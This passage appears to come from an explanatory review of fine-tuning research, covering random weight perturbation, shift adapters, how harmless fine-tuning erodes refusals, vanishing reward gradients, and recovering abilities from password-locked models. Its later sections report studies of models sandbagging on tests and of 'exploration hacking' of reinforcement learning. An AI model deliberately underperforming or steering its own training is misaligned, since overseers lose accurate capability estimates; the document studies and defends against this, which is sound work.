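For strong models, even the selection was mostly unnecessary, though it still mattered for weaker ones. Dufour and colleagues sampled answers from the unmodified OLMo model and took a majority vote, which scored 92.1% on Countdown, against 91.7% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with this model, so they seem to have greatly underestimated the simplest alternative to RandOpt.

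RandOpt's scores are therefore weak evidence that large models have specialists nearby, since voting over varied answers can produce similar gains. The density measurements are stronger evidence because they score each changed model individually. Dufour and colleagues say their results don't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights.

Random guessing also depends on pretraining. Gan and Isola found that it didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and that its scores stayed near zero at every model size when it started from untrained weights. They reproduced the pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some random changes to the weights made the network continue a straight line well, but none did without pretraining. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good at them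 that random changes couldn't improve it.

### One vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked at what fine-tuning changes inside the model. If z is the input to a layer and μ is the average of z over many inputs, LoRA's contribution to the layer's output splits into two parts:

ABz = ABμ + AB(z − μ)

The first part is the same whatever the model is reading. Across 18 language models, keeping only that part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. (Removing it still left 61%, so either part could do much of the work.)

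They then trained a constant directly, using a shift adapter that adds one learned vector to the output of each layer. Its accuracy averaged 0.746 over the 18 models and 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, it trained about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA trained 9.2 million. Because the adapter adds the same vectors for every input, the frozen model must be doing all the computation that distinguishes one question from another. This is the clearest evidence that much of fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has.

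Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise the vectors have to be, using nine behaviours such as answering in French or copying the input. A trained vector typically kept at least half of its effect when they scaled it to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its length, or rotated it by up to 50°. They call the set of vectors that work a region, and propose that random guessing succeeds when a guess lands in one.

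To test this, they repeated Gan and Isola's search with 300 guesses at each of several noise levels. They kept the best 20 and counted a guess as an expert if it still improved accuracy by at least ten points on new questions. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but in ten models, at most 3% of the selected guesses were experts. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and 12% for Qwen3.6-27B, so size alone doesn't predict success across models.

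For the nine behaviours, the search found experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It succeeded more often for wider regions, finding experts for 17% of the widest quarter and none of the narrowest. No guess produced an expert at answering in French or talking like a pirate, although gradient descent found shifts that achieved both at least in part.

The explanation in terms of regions is incomplete, however. In 40,000 dimensions, fewer than 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ random directions lie within 50° of any given direction, so uniformly random shifts would almost never land in such a region. Random changes to the weights may shift a model's activations mainly along a few directions, which would make success more likely. The experts for GSM8K also moved the activations at a median angle of about 77° to the trained shift (a cosine of 0.23). They may have gone only part of the way towards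 the trained solution, or improved in some other way.

### When the ability isn't there

These experiments mostly test abilities the model already has from pretraining. Gröger and colleagues also included two tasks that a model could not have learned in pretraining, a letter cipher and a table of words with arbitrary answers. The constant part of LoRA's change preserved only 74% of the gain on these two, compared with 92% on simple rules such as copying the input. But a shift adapter trained directly on them did as well as LoRA, so a constant vector can store a small amount of new information when the model has already learned how to use it.

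Gröger and colleagues showed where this fails by training shift adapters on four models to apply rules with three possible answers to lists of made-up words. Before training, they checked whether a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from the original model's activations. It could for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and the shift adapters scored between 70% and 100% on new lists. For rules based on the total number of letters or vowels, both the classifier and the adapters stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. On the vowel rule, a LoRA of rank 64 reached 55% and 52% in two of the models, so larger changes could add a little of what was missing.

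The same difference appears over the course of pretraining. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but a shift adapter could do so in only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked in 38 to 41. The model needed more pretraining before a constant shift was enough, which fits Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that intrinsic dimension falls as pretraining continues.

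An adapter's size also strictly limits how much new information it can hold. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained are 208 bits, so they can't reliably store more than 208 arbitrary yes-or-no facts, however good the optimiser is. They can select among things the model can already do, but a new body of knowledge has to fit in the parameters that fine-tuning can change. This is why leaving material out of pretraining may restrict a model more than training it later to suppress that material. We can't tell from results on school mathematics how many parameters a new body of knowledge would need.

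## Why does fine-tuning change behaviour it was not aimed at?

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that its training data does not cover. Researchers have studied this mostly in chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning such a model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer of them. But a simple argument about high-dimensional space suggests that this should hardly ever happen.

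Suppose a model has n weights and its refusals depend on only d directions in weight space. A random step puts about 1/n of its squared length in each direction, so about d/n of it falls in the directions that affect refusals. With 1,000 such directions and 3 billion weights, that fraction is about 3 in 10 million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, turn this argument into a theorem before explaining why it fails. They measure damage as the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's answers to the relevant prompts. They treat the original answers as ideal, so the damage is zero at the original weights. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is roughly

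½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the Hessian of the divergence at the original weights. A random step of length η does an expected damage of ½η² times the average eigenvalue of F. If F has 1,000 eigenvalues of 100 and the rest are zero, a step of length 0.1 within the sensitive directions does a damage of 0.5. A random step of the same length does about 0.0000002, three million times less.

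### What harmless data does to refusals

Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on popular datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of responses with the worst rating rose in every case.

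| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The effect has persisted in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 fulfilled none of the harmful requests in the test before fine-tuning, but fulfilled 59.6% and 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Results with Dolly and with Qwen2.5 models followed the same trend. Other abilities that the models had recently learned, such as answering science questions, declined much less.

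The size of the effect varies with the model and the fine-tuning method. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 100 school mathematics problems, then scored the harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's average rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but LLaMA-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When they used LoRA instead of changing all the weights, LLaMA's score didn't rise after fine-tuning on either the mathematics problems or a dataset of dialogue summaries. The paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is therefore too strong.

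Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety, while extra passes through the data didn't always increase the damage. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca data cut the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples did no better, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

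### Real updates are not random

The theorem assumes an update in a random direction, but the direction of a real update depends on the training data. For the model with 3 billion weights, an update with 1% of its length in the sensitive directions does 300 times the damage the theorem predicts.

There are good reasons to expect some overlap. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews work suggesting that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, where the model starts to refuse or comply. Nearly every answer in a dataset like Alpaca complies, so training on it directly affects the model's predictions for those tokens. Qi and colleagues tested an extreme version by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained it to be obedient and to open its answers by agreeing. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 87.3%.

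The same review lists other possible causes. Safety may depend on a small set of weights that fine-tuning overwrites. Models may also tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues look instead at how similar the fine-tuning data are to the safety-training data in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Springer and colleagues doubt that similarity is enough to explain the damage, because tasks that look alike can have very different effects on safety.

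*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) questions whether safety has directions of its own. The directions that strongly affected harmful behaviour also strongly affected useful behaviour. If that holds generally, a gradient computed to make the model more useful will often point partly along directions that matter for safety, and the reassuring argument fails at the first step of training.

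### How curvature can bend the path

Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, in which the gradient starts perpendicular to every sensitive direction. Training can still drift into those directions, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

An example with two variables shows how this happens. Let x be a direction that helps with the new task and y a direction that matters for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − kxy. Its slope is −1 − ky in the x direction and −kx in the y direction. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the slope in y is zero, so the first step changes only x. But once x is positive, the slope in y is negative and training starts to increase y. After a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), x is about t and y is about ½kt².

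If the damage to safety is ½λy², it grows as λk²t⁴/8. With k = 0.1 and λ = 100, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety can look intact for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

In general, if g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is its Hessian, then

change in weights = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

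The first term describes movement in a straight line. The second describes how the path bends because the gradient changes to roughly g − tHg as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

Springer and colleagues call their set of assumptions the alignment instability condition. It has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all of the behaviour's sensitivity to the weights.
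- **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions at the start.
- **Curvature coupling.** The bend Hg does have a component in them, with a size of at least γ after weighting by how sensitive each direction is.

They conclude that, under these assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. They call this degradation "structurally inevitable", but that is true only for a model and a dataset that meet all three conditions. If the bend also avoids the sensitive directions, the result predicts no damage.

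The proof also has a gap. It approximates the damage by a quadratic, with an error that may be as large as a constant times t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the error could be much larger than the effect. The fourth-power law holds in the two-variable example, where the damage is exactly quadratic, but the proof doesn't establish it for networks in general.

The main proof also assumes that the sensitive directions stay fixed, although one of the paper's objections to the random-update theorem is that these directions change as the weights move. An appendix allows them to rotate and derives the same law, provided the curvature coupling outweighs the rotation.

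### What the experiments tested

To test for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them by random projection, and used them to estimate F for each weight matrix. A few eigenvalues dominated in every layer, but some of this concentration was unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. A pruning experiment they cite is more convincing, because modifying a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety while modifying a random 3% had a negligible effect.

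They also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the actual weight change from fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the score was clearly higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary data. The overlap score failed to detect one important case, 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected as likely to break safety. Those examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, but their overlap score was close to that of harmless data.

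With LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F doesn't capture, or that the score needs to include curvature.

They didn't measure the curvature coupling, which required too much computation, or check whether damage grows as the fourth power of training time. The overlap score can't show whether the path bent into the sensitive directions or pointed into them from the start, because it depends only on where the weights end up and would be high in both cases. A curve of damage against training time could help distinguish the two. If the initial gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, doubling the time early in training should multiply the damage by about 4 rather than 16.

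### Basins and the directions that leave them

Other work measures safety directly at many points around a model. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models, including Llama-2 and Llama-3, in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance, beyond which their safety collapsed abruptly, although they still wrote fluently. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the safety basin. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples moved its weights out of the basin, but adding 100 safe examples kept them inside.

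Chen and colleagues, who found similar basins for other abilities and a cliff in the worst-case direction, also tested directions that fine-tuning had taken. They scaled each one to the same length as the random directions, and the results fell between the two extremes:

- Towards another official version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data were similar to the original's, safety held up about as well as in a random direction.
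- In the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the basin was narrower and its edges were sharper.
- In the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

The insecure code that causes emergent misalignment also gave a narrower safety basin than secure code, with little difference in general knowledge.

Harmful directions like these are compatible with the bound that Chen and colleagues derived from 100,000 random samples. Under that bound, up to 10% of directions could damage safety with noise of 0.01 per weight, and up to 35% with noise of 0.02. Those noise levels are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where the safety score along one random direction stayed perfect only up to 0.001.

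Their distance measurements also show how much direction matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate that the edge of the basin is at a distance of about 251 in random directions, based on noise of 0.003 per weight.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
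| From the chat model back to its base model | 26 |
| Edge of the basin in random directions | 251 |

The base model is the version that existed before chat and safety training. It lies only about a tenth of the way from the chat model to the edge of the basin, so the basin can't be a ball in which every model is safe. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights about 1/3,500 of the distance to the edge. A fine-tuned model may therefore have lost its refusals even if it is still close to the original.

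Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every direction, for a model that adds random noise to its weights before each use. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per weight, moving the weights a distance D can change the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about D/(2.5σ). With σ = 0.003, the guarantee becomes uninformative at a distance of about 0.0075, where it allows a drop from 1 to 0. A tighter version extends the useful range only to about 0.01, so neither version covers any of the fine-tuning runs in the table.

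They also conjecture that benign fine-tuning, which they define as training on data similar to the model's original training data, should do no more damage than random noise, since it is meant to improve the model. The narrower basin in the Alpaca direction suggests that the conjecture fails for many datasets usually considered harmless.

Making a model more robust to noise in its weights seems to reduce the side effects of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model while adding noise to its weights, then fine-tuned it and a normally pretrained model on Alpaca. Loss on the kind of text used in pretraining rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the normal model and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained one. This is evidence about forgetting in a small model, and the experiment didn't measure refusals.

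### Why the edge looks like a cliff

Whether the basin has a flat floor depends on how researchers score the model. Chen and colleagues saw a flat floor when they marked each answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, but a smooth landscape when they used the probabilities that the model gave to the answers.

Suppose a model has a 0.99 probability of starting its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and a 0.01 probability of starting with agreement. If it always picks the more likely option, it refuses. Now suppose a change to the weights lowers the probability of refusal to 0.6. The model still refuses, so its safety score is unchanged, but the loss on the refusal has risen from 0.01 to 0.51. Once the probability falls below 0.5, the model complies and the score drops at once.

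This may also be why Peng and colleagues saw general abilities decline gradually while Chen and colleagues saw basins. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier paper, which measured ability using likelihoods. They don't think thresholds explain everything, because a model within the basin often reworded its solution and still reached the right answer.

The smooth growth in damage that Springer and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a sudden loss of refusals. Their measure is based on probabilities, so it can rise steadily for some time before any answer changes. A developer who checks only whether a fine-tuned model still refuses could miss this early damage, but measuring the probability of refusal would reveal it.

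### Are perpendicular updates safe or dangerous?

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment direction, which runs from an unaligned model to its aligned version. In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost perpendicular to this direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, and moving that way quickly destroyed safety. Moving along the alignment direction mostly preserved it. This seems to contradict the reassuring argument that updates perpendicular to the sensitive directions are safe.

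The two claims concern different directions. A small step along Springer and colleagues' sensitive directions does a lot of damage, whereas the model can move a long way along Yang and colleagues' alignment direction without much damage. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore offers no protection. It isn't a sign of danger either, since nearly every direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found to be safe.

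Yang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are special because they are even closer to perpendicular than random updates, which they report have a cosine of 0.0085. But random directions in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001, so their comparison probably doesn't cover the whole weight space.

Their method, AsFT, penalises the perpendicular part of each update. When 10% of the training data was harmful, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Nearly all of any update is perpendicular to a single direction, so the penalty may work mostly by keeping the weights close to where they started.

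### Does fine-tuning erase safety training?

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of a model's safety training survives fine-tuning. For six models, they correlated the loss on each example before fine-tuning with the loss after it. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful content and between −0.06 and 0.55 for ordinary content. In a two-dimensional slice of Llama-3-8B's loss landscape, the pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for ordinary content. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space instead of erasing it.

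A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlation ignores changes that affect every example equally. If the loss on every harmful text fell by 2, the correlation would still be 1, even though the model would be much more likely to produce those texts. In Llama-3-8B, the average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09. The curvature result comes from a single slice, which may not represent other directions.

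Bach and colleagues also suggest that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning on a task leaves mostly undisturbed. This conflicts with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, which found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions inside the model. Bach and colleagues measured the loss, while the other paper measured weight changes and activations, so the two results don't settle whether safety has a region of its own.

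Refusals can be restored easily. Bach and colleagues adjusted fine-tuned models to raise the loss on harmful examples, using curvature to limit the effect on the task the models had just learned. The share of harmful responses fell to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and zero in Llama-2-7B. This is consistent with the original safety behaviour surviving fine-tuning, but the repair used harmful examples, so it may instead have taught the models to refuse again.

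## When does training miss a behaviour the model could show?

Fine-tuning can change behaviour unintentionally, and it can also fail to produce a behaviour the model is already capable of. A small change to the weights may be enough, as it was for school mathematics, but training can miss that change if the reward provides no gradient towards it.

### Rewards that a model almost never earns

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and that it answers correctly with probability p. The expected reward is then p, and

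gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

The factor p makes the gradient vanish as success becomes rare. Reinforcement learning also has to estimate this gradient from the model's own answers. If p is one in a million, 10,000 answers have only about a 1% chance of including a success. When there are no successes, every reward is zero, and the rewards contain no information about which way to move the weights.

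Supervised fine-tuning avoids both problems. Someone supplies a correct answer, and training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The gradient of this loss has no factor of p, so a demonstration gives a usable gradient however unlikely the model was to produce the answer.

Suppose a single weight w sets the chance of success, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), a standard formula for turning a score into a probability. The slope of p is p(1 − p), while the slope of log p is 1 − p. With a learning rate of 1, raising p to one half takes the following number of steps, even if reward training uses the exact slope.

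| Starting p | Chance of a success in 10,000 answers | Steps using the reward | Steps using demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | about 110 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 1,000,000 | 15 |

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that, for any input, the size of the expected reward's gradient is at most the reward's standard deviation raised to the power of 2/3, times a factor that depends on the length of the answer and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Training can therefore stall on a question where nearly every answer earns the same reward, even if a much better answer exists. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the stalled questions still contribute almost nothing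 compared with the others.

To check that poor sampling wasn't the whole explanation, Razin and colleagues used small classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They taught each network several labels per example, then, for some examples, rewarded a label it had not been taught. Reward training made very slow progress on those examples, though it did well when it rewarded a label the network already used. Supervised training quickly learned both kinds of example.

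In the same paper, reward training alone reached an average reward of 0.10 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates and more random outputs didn't help. After a supervised phase with only 1% of the examples and 40% of the steps, reward training reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. These models were small by current standards, but the obstacle remains. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same question, so it has no gradient when they all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

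### Getting a stalled search moving

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a maze-like task. Ten paths of ten points each led out from a centre, and the model had to list the path to a given end point. It never succeeded, and neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three methods meant to help with rare rewards changed that. The three methods gave credit for individual steps or encouraged varied answers. Two of them calculated the credit for each step from how often attempts succeeded after it, so they provided no signal when every attempt failed. Using stronger models to judge the steps did produce a signal, but training on it led to repetitive nonsense.

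Adding an equal number of easier mazes, with five paths of five points, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these easier mazes solved about 65% of the hard ones. But when the easy mazes had only two paths, the model learned to check two and then commit to an answer, which didn't help on mazes with ten.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit instead. Their model had to write programs in an invented language, and it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases each program passed, but this soon stopped helping, and the rate of complete solutions remained below 1%. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly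 to nearly 100%.

The partial credit only had to make correct programs common enough to be rewarded, not teach the task. Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. Anyone who had stopped the run during the long flat stretch would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that other remedies did not easily fix exploration failures in simple grid worlds: finer-grained credit, different prompts, a longer memory of past actions and bonuses for randomness.

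These experiments show that a task can be learnable even when the reward for it is always zero. The model may not have had the ability all along, though, because it could have learned something new from the easier mazes or the partial credit.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test whether training can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

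On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations by a weaker model restored only part of the ability, however many were used. Training on one locked subject also unlocked others, even those with a different password, but training on subjects that had never been locked did little.

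Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in criticising code, where the locked model's weak answers were sometimes good enough to reward. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model whose answers were so bad that there was little to reward, and learning was slow or failed. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't recover anything. The locked model had the ability in all these cases, so the failures occurred because reinforcement learning didn't find enough good answers to reward.

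Later studies made the test harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team altered five copies of a 70-billion-weight model, making some of them sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability) on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't sandbagging didn't restore it, which agrees with the earlier result on subjects that had never been locked.

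But the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly after it was allowed to train them. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Even when nobody can supply correct demonstrations, imperfect ones can help. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models trained to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, using a weaker model as the supervisor. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, supervised fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers recovered 85% to 94% of performance, and less when the supervisor was very weak. Reinforcement learning alone failed, but fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably. MATS, a research fellowship programme, explains that the weak demonstrations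 break the sandbagging, after which reinforcement learning can bring out the rest of the performance. We would expect this from the factor p, since even mediocre demonstrations can make good answers common enough to reward.

A model could in principle influence what it is trained to do through what it tries during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that this is a possible failure of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable models.

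### Why one demonstration can be enough

A single worked solution can't teach a model to program, but it can show the model which of two existing behaviours to use. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found evidence of a switch between behaviours in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In a few layers, they set the activations' component along one direction to its value when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions without changing any weights.

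The switch had a threshold. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level over the first part of that range, then rose steeply about 61% of the way along. Setting the position to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the gap. Someone who moved the position a little and checked the accuracy would have missed the ability, although moving it further in the same direction would have restored it fully. Supervised fine-tuning can presumably cross a range where accuracy is flat because, as with refusals, the loss can change before the chosen answer does.

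This result may depend heavily on how the models were locked. The same method failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, which redirects activations each time the model runs. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Even so, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities.

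*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for a sign that fine-tuning has revealed a behaviour rather than taught it. When the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight Gemma model to express emotional distress, a known hidden behaviour, training 5% of the LoRA parameters worked about as well as training all of them. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. Gemma can presumably write Greek and mention birds already, so the difference seems to measure how ready the model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish fine-tuning that reveals a behaviour from fine-tuning that teaches one, which could make such tests more precise.

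### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

If developers could estimate the probability p of a success without waiting for one, they could predict whether reward training would get started and how often a deployed model would fail in some rare but serious way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem by feeding random text to small language models and estimating how often a particular token would be the top prediction. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

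One approach, importance sampling, estimates how often a rare output occurs by favouring inputs that produce it, then correcting for that bias. For example, a fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million attempts. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time does so in 12% of attempts. Multiplying that 12% by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, the ratio of the two coins' probabilities for such a run, gives the fair coin's one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose text that made the target token more likely, then made the same kind of correction.

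The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Its best version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them across samples. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

Search-based sampling did better than the other approach, and both beat plain sampling. But search has to find at least one example. Wu and Hilton point out that if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given output would be infeasible, although we could easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

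*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ranks the methods differently from Wu and Hilton on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero. Without it, the search methods often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate.

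Parulekar and Liu's own method works on activations and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one in ten activations passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, then one in a million passes all six. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on two of the three models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the third. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate.

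Developers can't yet use these results to predict whether reward training will work on a large model. The benchmark uses models of one to four layers, random text and a single output token. Reinforcement learning depends instead on how often a model gives a good full answer to a fixed question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to this case, using importance sampling to estimate how often repeated attempts at one question yield a rare harmful answer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that needs no samples but covers only networks with random weights.

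### When failure is evidence of absence

A failed training run is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the run would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model with the ability shows it once in a million answers. A reinforcement-learning run that samples 10,000 answers would almost certainly fail whether or not the model has the ability, so its failure lowers our estimate only to 49.7%. If supervised fine-tuning would restore the ability 95% of the time when the model has it, a failed fine-tuning run lowers the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

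If a model fails all of 10,000 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.03%. But that bound applies only to the model's current behaviour. A password-locked model can fail every time without the password at a task it does well when given the password.

The strongest evidence that a model lacks an ability is that it doesn't improve after supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the task itself. Even this evidence can mislead. In Greenblatt and colleagues' code-criticism task, training on good demonstrations never brought the model up to its performance with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Failure after training on poor demonstrations, or on a different task, is much weaker evidence. Nearly all the evidence on recovery comes from models that researchers deliberately locked, so nobody knows whether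 95% recovery is realistic for abilities hidden for other reasons.

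## Why is there nearly always an adversarial example nearby?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, using optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. A classifier's decision boundaries separate the regions of image space that it labels differently. Carlini told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that in high dimensions almost every point is very close to one of these boundaries, although a search in random directions makes the boundary seem far away.

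### Close, but not in a random direction

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and the nearest boundary is flat and 1 unit away along the perpendicular. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each number by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the change is smaller than one step and nobody would see it.

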